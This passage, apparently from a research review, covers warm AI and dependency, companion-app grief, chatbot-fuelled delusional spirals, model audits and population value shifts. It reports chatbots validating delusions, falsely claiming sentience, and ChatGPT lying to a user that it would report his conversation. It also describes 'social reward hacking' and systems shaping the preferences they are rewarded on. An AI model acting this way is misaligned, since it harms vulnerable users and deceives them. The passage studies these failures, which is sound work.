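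Most of the overall rise came on the last Friday, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. On earlier Fridays they could expect to talk to it again on Monday, so the same question meant something different on the last one. Being sad that something is ending also differs from feeling driven to seek it out. People feel sad on the last day of a holiday they enjoyed, but this rarely means they are dependent on holidays.

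The question about future companionship is a more direct measure of wanting, and warm AI raised scores on it too. Talking about emotional subjects rather than policy raised them by a further 7.5 points. Neither warmth nor subject had a significant effect a month after a single session, so repetition seems to matter. But the answers are intentions, and nobody has reported whether the participants went on to use AI companions.

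Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or stay to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9). The share who stayed did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

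Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of around λ = 0.5 and were lower at the full dose. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that users are put off when a machine claims too much life experience.

To see where real products fall on this scale, they scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models grew more relationship-seeking over that period, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, roughly halfway between plain Llama and the dose that people found most appealing. A company that tuned its chatbot for popularity would probably end up near the dose that creates the most attachment, even if that wasn't its aim.

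### How many people showed signs of dependency

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the AI) and wanting (sadness at the end of the week) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

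They describe the 23.0% whose liking fell and whose wanting rose as showing signals of dependency formation. To express how much warm AI adds to that share, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21% of people showed the pattern with a cold version and about 25% with a warm one. The figure of 1 in 23 is the difference between the two versions, not the share of users who become dependent.

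Companion apps combine a warm manner with intimate subjects. The researchers found harm in roughly 27% of people who had both and 18% of people who had neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points and a number needed to harm of 11. Warmth alone and emotional subjects alone each had a number needed to harm of 23, or about 4.3 percentage points, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the two. Warmth and intimacy each seem to add some risk, with little sign that either makes the other worse.

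The figure of 23 is also very uncertain. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and on a two-sided test the result would be right at the edge of significance. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 9 points. The evidence for the combined effect is stronger (p = 0.002), but that effect could still plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points, which corresponds to a number needed to harm between 7 and 35.

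The pattern is a loose definition of dependency because it counts only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point was in the same group as someone who had come to dislike the AI. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the average. Since average sadness was rising, a person whose answers hardly changed would tend to count as wanting the AI more. The 23.0% should therefore not be read as a rate of addiction, but the comparison between warm and cold versions is still fair because both groups were sorted in the same way.

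### No gain in health, and the comparisons chance did not make

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact, which the team combined into scores for emotional and social health. Warm AI made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation (+2.5 points), though this effect shrank over the weeks. It made no difference to emotional or social health, where the gaps between the warm and cold versions were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects that fit the data, had upper limits of 0.05 and 0.10. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out a benefit more than half the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

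These questionnaires might miss subtler changes in people's relationships. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached those closest to them.

Talking about their feelings for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did (−0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.033). That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

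The researchers then compared both groups with people who had had a single session, to see whether emotional conversations had done harm or just less good. Those who had debated policy for a month were in better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had talked about feelings were no different from it. Kirk and colleagues concluded that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study. People willing to sign up for 20 conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, and a month of regular paid activity might lift someone's spirits whatever it involved. The paper also reports the benefit of policy debates as 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be near the middle of that range,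 so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

Two other findings could also reflect differences between the people involved. People in the month-long study were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in the single-session study, and people who felt sadder at the end of the week were more interested in future AI companionship. The trial shows that warm AI was no better for health than cold AI, but it cannot show whether talking to AI for a month is better than not talking to it, because nobody in either study went without AI.

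Each week, participants also talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a real £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reporting the results of these conversations separately. Those results will be directly relevant to the concern that warmth makes people easier to influence.

### Coming to believe that AI is conscious

Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they thought AI is actually conscious, has feelings, is aware of itself, and feels pleasure or pain. A month of using warm AI raised the impression of consciousness by 11 points and belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5, though most participants still did not believe it. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so using one chatbot changed people's views of other AI assistants too. A single session did not detectably change belief that AI is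 conscious (+0.88 points, p = 0.403).

The warm and cold versions were the same model with one list of numbers added or subtracted, and nothing in their inner workings made the warm ones better candidates for consciousness. Participants were responding to the model's manner, whether or not AI can be conscious.

Weeks of real conversation can therefore make AI seem to have more of a mind. This is the first step in Kim and McGill's account of how emotional AI makes other people seem less human. Kirk and colleagues did not ask whether participants' opinion of human beings had fallen, so the next step remains untested over weeks of use.

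### Heavy use and personal disclosure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a text version, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discussing personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

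An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice had modest advantages that faded with heavy use. In the revised analysis that October, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

Only time spent was not randomly assigned, so people who were already having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues' trial cannot settle this, because everyone in it was supposed to talk for the same five to ten minutes. Randomised trials have so far tested light use and found little effect on health, while the worrying associations are with heavy use that people chose. A trial that offered randomly chosen heavy users an incentive to cut down would help show whether heavy use itself causes harm.

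Surveys of companion users have the same limitation. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats, more than 413,000 messages in all. Intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to turn to, and most strongly among those who had come mainly for companionship, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. Other intense users were doing well, especially those who found their use meaningful or took pride in it.

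Users who were readier to share sensitive information with their AI companion tended to have lower wellbeing, although sharing something private with another person usually goes with feeling better. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers suggested that one reason may be that a chatbot cannot confide in return as a friend can. A simpler explanation is that people with more problems have more to disclose. The survey also asked users to choose a single main purpose, such as entertainment or a relationship, so someone who started for fun and continued for companionship had to pick one.

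Kirk and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether disclosure itself lowers wellbeing, because it randomly assigned who talked about personal matters. Those participants became more comfortable with disclosure over the weeks. As Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest, they ended with lower emotional health than the policy group, but the difference was tiny. If disclosure itself lowers companion users' wellbeing by much more than that, it must be because they disclose more, do it for longer, or are more vulnerable to begin with.

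Following people for longer can at least show what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. PsyPost's headline sums up the study's cautious conclusion: *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The caution is right, because a divorce or an illness could lead someone to a chatbot in spring and leave them lonelier by autumn even if the chatbot had no effect.

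### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

Psychologists disagree about whether to call these bonds attachment. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that these did not demonstrate true attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, explains the standard they applied. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort in distress, feels distress when separated, and uses them as a secure base, whose support gives the person the confidence to explore the world.

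They set a similarly high bar for addiction. Someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance does not necessarily have a disorder. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues' participants could hardly have met this standard, since they were paid to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule. The participants did show distress at separation, and their wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions resembles turning to someone for comfort. But the trial did not test whether the AI served as a secure base. Such a test could measure, for example, whether people with an AI companion are more willing to apply for a job or talk to a stranger.

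The review has weaknesses. It covers only 12 studies from 2010 to 2025, two of them preprints, and the team does not claim to have found every relevant one. The team no longer had the records of its original database searches, so it had to recheck each source. Few researchers had set out to test all four parts of attachment, so the review's conclusion that such bonds have not yet been proven does not mean they don't exist.

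Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School takes the opposite view. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, he calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they respond personally, are always available and carry little risk of rejection. In one study, Replika users rated their AI companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, whereas users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. These ratings are good evidence that the bond matters to people, but not that it works as a secure base.

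Applying the addiction label and withholding it both have practical consequences. Shen (2026), who analysed 334 Reddit entries on chatbot addiction, notes that critics doubt the concept because there is too little evidence that people's lives are impaired, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed. For someone judging a particular user, it is more useful to ask how the chatbot affects that person's life and whether they can stop than to decide on a label. A person who talks to a chatbot for an hour each evening and still sees friends is in a different position from one who has tried to stop and can't.

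Differences between users may also explain why their reported experiences vary so much. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. They propose that the AI intensifies the user's existing emotional state, so some people gain confidence and others feel even worse. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that intense use went with low wellbeing mainly among people with few social ties. But interviewing people still in such relationships leaves out those who got bored and left. The proposal is also hard to disprove because it can explain good, neutral and bad outcomes. Researchers could test it by checking whether people's mood before a trial predicts whether warm AI makes them feel better or worse.

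### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes alter or withdraw a model that people have become attached to. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Pang and colleagues recount that moderators of its Reddit community posted suicide hotlines, and that the company later restored the feature for existing users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less sycophantic model that users found colder. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

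De Freitas and colleagues treated the two updates as natural experiments and analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

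The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the distress, because a company changed the product for everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to users' own troubles. The number of distressed users is much less clear. Angry users are more likely than contented ones to post about an unpopular update, so a small share of users could account for the rise from 13% to 38% of posts. De Freitas also points out that Reddit attracts heavy users and that words in a post are not a clinical assessment.

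*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (2026), a review by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, covers 14 studies of users whose AI companion had changed or vanished. The studies describe separation distress, symptoms of depression, and a grief that people find hard to share because others do not take it seriously. Because the studies focused on users who had experienced such a loss, and the review included only papers that were free to read, it cannot establish how common this grief is. The reviewers add that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

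*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, compares the anger and distress over Replika's change to withdrawal from an addictive behaviour, though it does not call them diagnosable. Grief explains these reactions at least as well, because some users behaved as though they had lost someone in particular. Someone who only craved warm conversation could get it from another chatbot within minutes. But Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that some users avoided every chatbot after a loss, while others exported their old conversations and wrote prompts to recreate the same companion on another platform.

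De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and is not a problem in itself, but he worries that it exposes them to a company's decisions. The GPT-5 update shows how awkward those decisions can be. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give a good reason to make a chatbot less sycophantic, but for some users its approval was part of the character they loved, and losing it felt like losing a friend.

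## Recognising when an experience turns delusional

Someone who grieves for a discontinued chatbot may know that it was software. But a few users come to believe that their chatbot is a goddess, or that it has chosen them as a prophet, and rearrange their lives around the belief. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot build such a belief over a long exchange, each confirming what the other has said.

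### What counts as a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Common themes include persecution, having special powers or importance (grandiosity), and being secretly loved by someone (erotomania). Under the manual's glossary, a belief does not count as a delusion if other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept it, such as an article of religious faith.

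A delusion is a belief, so a self-transcendent state can't be a delusion by itself. The man who called his silence with Sophia transcendent was describing how it felt. He would have been delusional only if he had concluded something false from it, such as that the robot had healed him, and kept believing it whatever the evidence.

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", but psychosis can also involve hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. A chat log may contain signs of delusions, but a diagnosis requires assessing the person. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the case reports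 cannot show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### From an ordinary conversation to a spiral

Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. Several began with ordinary tasks. One asked for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified the chatbot as a mystical being from the texts they had written together. A third tried to found a church. One participant, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

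These beliefs were not always fixed at the start. One user who was discussing AI sentience showed the chatbot contrary evidence from articles and people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. A person who brings counterevidence is still testing the belief, and a chatbot that explains the evidence away can stop them from testing it further.

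Asking the chatbot whether it is telling the truth is no safeguard. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review, and when he asked whether that was true, it said yes.

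### What the messages contained

The 19 logs held 391,562 messages. Moore and colleagues sorted them with 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. On average across the 19 people, delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of user messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages. Averaging each person's rate keeps the heaviest users from dominating the results (one person's log made up 31% of all messages). Pooling the messages instead gives about 15% and 24%.

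All 19 participants expressed friendship towards the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest at least five times. After a romantic message from the participant or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position.

That result does not show that affection keeps people talking. Comparing messages at the same relative position mostly means comparing conversation lengths, because 500 messages remain halfway through a 1,000-message conversation and only five remain halfway through a ten-message one. Romantic messages were concentrated in long conversations, perhaps because affection lengthens conversations or because long conversations give affection time to develop.

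### How reliable the coding was

A team that included a psychiatrist read the logs, drafted 53 codes and narrowed them to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match. To check the results, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Half were messages that Gemini had flagged, and half were chosen at random.

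Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 77.9% of these messages. Since some agreement happens by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa was (0.78 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57. A similar measure of the humans' agreement with one another was 0.61, so the task was hard for people too.

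The overall figure does not show the large differences between codes. Human judges agreed with 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini flagged as false claims of sentience, and found none that it had missed. For delusional thinking by users, they agreed with only 8 of 12 and found two missed cases among the other eight messages. False alarms raise the 15.5% figure while missed cases lower it, and 20 messages are too few to tell which effect is larger. The evidence is weaker still for the most alarming finding, that chatbots often encouraged users' violent thoughts. Judges confirmed only 3 of 10 messages flagged as encouraging violence, and Moore and colleagues give the rate as 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

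The code for delusion also differs from the DSM definition. It picks out messages whose writer seems to believe something impossible or highly implausible, without testing whether contrary evidence would change the writer's mind. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that this method may misclassify religious and figurative statements. Thinking that AI might be conscious does not make someone delusional either, and a month with a warm chatbot nudged ordinary British adults toward that view.

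The sample has no comparison group. These logs were full of flattery, but the logs of heavy users who come to no harm may be too. Participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often such conversations go wrong. Medical histories would help show who was already unwell. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

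### Who keeps the spiral going

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to study how delusional messages from each side predict later ones. In their statistical model, each delusional message adds an influence that fades:

influence after *t* turns = β × 0.5^(*t* ÷ half-life)

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot (β = 5.68, half-life 0.46 turns). The chatbot's influence on users started weaker but lasted longer (β = 1.25, half-life 0.81 turns). Here β is the starting strength of the influence, and each extra point multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. After three turns, the user's influence falls to about 0.06 and the chatbot's to about 0.10.

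The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on what it wrote next, averaging 1.09, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the other three paths. A chatbot that has called someone a prophet tends to keep doing so. Starting a new conversation might break the pattern, but one participant kept pasting the same ritual message into new conversations to bring a character back.

The order of messages does not show what caused them. A user in a manic episode may write delusional messages for hours whatever the chatbot answers, or the user and the chatbot may both stay on one subject. The coding could also exaggerate the pattern, because Gemini judged each message with the three previous ones as context, so one delusional message may have made later ones look delusional. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

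### Testing chatbots with simulated believers

Researchers can safely test the chatbot's side of a spiral by having another AI model play the user. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional users from features of 40 reported cases. Some believed they had received a spiritual or messianic revelation, some believed an AI was sentient or godlike, and some were emotionally dependent on an AI. In each 16-turn conversation, the user grew more distressed and finally mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. Matched conversations contained the same distress without the delusion.

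The study covered 4,200 conversations with six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41% of turns, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. Spiritual and messianic beliefs drew the most validation and the most encouragement of harm.

The weaker models could recognise distress but often failed to act on it. In the final phase, OLMo 3 7B suggested outside help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and in 22% of those with one. The longer a model accepted a delusional premise, the less likely it was to suggest help (*r* = −0.44). Clinicians aim for non-collusive empathy, acknowledging the person's fear or joy without agreeing with the false belief. GPT-5.5 came closest to this. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe but dismissed users' feelings more (0.71 compared with 0.38 on a scale from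 0 to 2).

Prompting the open models to look for a delusion and plan their reply made them less likely to confirm it. But they did not spot delusions reliably, and OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns.

Audit results can also depend on whether researchers use a chatbot's website or its programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the programming interface that most audits use. On the website, GPT-4o produced three times as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o's score was nearly twice as bad through the programming interface as on the website. When the team repeated a test through the programming interface two months later, the result had reversed.

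A good audit score therefore applies to one version of a model, used in one way, at one time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which need their own tests. Sixteen turns is also very few compared with the thousands of messages in most of the real logs.

### How many users show signs

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no new rates. The last column below assumes that the 2025 rates still hold.

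| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people belong in both rows. The estimates may also include many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose a condition affects one user in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of cases while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 99 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about 9% of those flagged would have the condition. A detector can also miss people who never mention their symptoms. In any group of 900 million, some people would be psychotic in a given week even if none of them used a chatbot.

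Hospital records identify patients more reliably but contain only what patients mention and staff write down. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Moore and colleagues report that the team found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The harms were not limited to delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that there were many more such cases, but that the study did not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

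Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases identified in that review were first episodes of psychosis. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable because they have not yet learned to recognise their symptoms. Clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about what led up to the illness.

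### Telling a spiritual experience from a harmful delusion

Beliefs that resemble delusions are fairly common in the general population. Mehta and colleagues note that the clinically significant ones differ mainly in how strongly people hold them, how much people think about them and how much distress they cause. An evaluator can therefore focus on how the person holds the belief and how it affects their life, and doesn't have to decide whether the divine can speak through a chatbot.

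| What to look at | More reassuring | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Can imagine being mistaken | Explains away every objection |
| Distress | Feels comforted, or briefly unsettled | Feels watched, or driven by an urgent mission |
| Functioning | Sleeps, works and keeps appointments | Stops sleeping, working or taking medication |
| Contact with others | Discusses it with friends or a religious community | Hides it, or trusts only the chatbot |

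No single sign is enough to show that an experience has become delusional. Devout people may hold their faith with complete conviction all their lives, and a healthy person may withdraw from others for a silent retreat. Distress can mislead in both directions, because a genuine religious experience may be frightening, while someone who thinks they have been chosen to save the world may feel wonderful. Loss of functioning is the most useful sign, since an evaluator can recognise it without judging the belief, but it may come late. Several changes within a few weeks deserve more concern than one strange belief that someone has held for years.

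Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) suggest in *You're Not Crazy* that becoming immersed in a chatbot and treating it as a god may be particular warning signs. A religious community usually includes people who might doubt a new revelation, while a chatbot that agrees with everything offers the comfort of a shared faith without that check.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Enya Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents later took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and she was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her curiosity about her ancestors was harmless, but the insomnia and confusion needed urgent attention. She also had a fever, and doctors investigated physical causes, so the chatbot may have shaped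 what she believed without causing the illness.

An evaluator who has only the chat log can still examine the chatbot's behaviour. It is worrying if the chatbot treats a revelation as fact, claims a unique bond with the user, or discourages them from asking anyone else. Evaluators can test for this by having a simulated user bring up a friend's doubts halfway through a long conversation, then checking whether the chatbot helps the user consider those doubts or explains them away.

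## Estimating effects on a whole population

Delusional spirals can ruin a person's life, but they seem to affect few users. A slight change in values could matter more to a society if it reached hundreds of millions of people. To estimate such an effect from an experiment, researchers need to know how many people use these systems and how often, how much one conversation changes their values, how quickly the change fades, whether different systems shift values in the same direction, and how much people vary in their response. Most laboratory studies measure only the effect of one conversation.

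The reach of emotionally attuned AI is easy to overestimate. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people have adopted language models, but the most common uses are writing, editing and generating ideas. In Britain, about 4% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every day. If each of them shifted by 0.4 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the national average would move by only 0.016 standard deviations (0.04 × 0.4).

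### Illustration 1: everyone shifts once

Suppose that scores for some value follow a bell curve, and that everyone's score moves by the same amount, *d*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

share above the old median = Φ(*d*)

share beyond the old top-5% mark = 1 − Φ(1.645 − *d*)

The old top-5% mark is the score that only one person in twenty used to exceed.

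| Shift | Above the old median | Beyond the old top-5% mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Everyone up by 0.05 | 52% | 5.5% |
| Everyone up by 0.4 | 66% | 11% |
| Half up by 0.4, half down by 0.4 | 50% | 6.4% |

The third row uses a shift of 0.4, about what Rahman and colleagues measured straight after a conversation, so it describes a country where everyone has just finished one. Even the tiny shift in the second row would move about 270,000 more people past the old mark in a country of 50 million adults. In the last row, both extremes grow while the average stays the same, so a survey that reported only averages would miss the change.

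### Whether different systems push the same way

The average shifts among users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were within about 10 degrees of one another on Schwartz's circle of values. With 50 people per group, each direction is uncertain by about 20 degrees either way, so the three directions may be the same or somewhat different. Each model also gave different people similar replies about the same dilemma. The average similarity of these replies was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages.

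In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a common direction across far more systems. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international study of what people believe and care about. Most models' answers differed more from those of their best-matching country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. Commercial models mostly came closest to a group of respondents, about one in ten, who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, though there were exceptions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three values are in the personal half of the circle, the half that Rahman and colleagues' participants moved towards.

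Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. That comparison is unfair to the models, because one person who answered the same questions many times would also vary less than a country's people do. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with the evidence for a claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. The original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but answers to the same prompt will naturally be more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the claim is true.

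Even if every system shifts people's values in the same direction, people won't necessarily become more alike, because adding 0.4 to everyone's score doesn't change the differences between them. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants converged on the same ranking of values. By the last round, chatbot users differed less from one another than control participants did, but only in how strongly they prioritized some values over others.

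People converge if the pull on each of them grows with their distance from the system. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) analyse this case for writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In their model, each writer ends up at:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the AI's style

Here λ is the pressure to conform. If it is 0.3 for everyone, any two writers' styles differ 70% as much as their preferred styles do. Retraining the AI on its users' writing changes the style they converge towards but does not bring them closer together. An AI personalised to each writer can preserve more variety. Writers may also conform more than is good for everyone, since each gains from sounding clear and standard but ignores what readers lose when a distinctive voice disappears. The mathematics could apply to values too, but nobody has estimated λ for them.

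### Illustration 2: a shift that builds up day by day

Now suppose that someone talks to a chatbot once a day. Each conversation adds 0.4, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the next day:

new shift = *r* × old shift + 0.4

The shift stops growing once each day's loss equals each day's gain, which happens at:

settled shift = 0.4 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Just after a conversation, the shift peaks at 0.44 if a tenth remains from one conversation to the next, and at 0.8 if half remains. By just before the next conversation, it has fallen to 0.04 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

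When *r* is close to 1, the formula gives impossibly large shifts. At 0.99 the shift settles at 40 standard deviations, which is more than the questionnaire can register. This is because, in the model, the hundredth conversation moves a person as far as the first and nothing resists the change. In a more realistic version, each conversation closes 40% of the gap between the person and some limit, such as the system's own leaning. If that limit is one standard deviation from the person's starting point, the shift settles at 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6*r*).

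| Fraction surviving to the next day | Settled shift, constant gain | Settled shift, gain shrinks near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.99 |

The two versions agree when shifts fade quickly but differ greatly when shifts last. The forecast therefore depends mostly on *r*, which nobody has measured from one day to the next. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared within minutes, so *r* may be close to zero for conversations that don't promote any value. It is probably higher for deliberate persuasion, some of which still had an effect two weeks later.

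### When systems learn from preferences they helped to form

Both versions treat the chatbot as fixed. In practice, developers retrain chatbots on users' preferences, which earlier conversations may already have shaped. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address this loop in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment means making AI systems act on human goals, which researchers have usually treated as fixed and independent of the AI. Socioaffective alignment means pursuing those goals while allowing for the influence that user and system have on each other. A close relationship can change both the goals developers are trying to serve and how users rate the system.

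The paper also warns of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. In the month-long trial of warm and cold AI, which Kirk also led, warmth increased people's wish for AI companionship. A developer who then trained a model to satisfy that wish would be meeting demand that the product had helped create.

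Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work through the incentives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does, here according to what a person wants. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates this at −100 now, but once he believes, he will rate each further dose at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that each step counts at the rating Bob gives it at the time. Three steps of influence then score:

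−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

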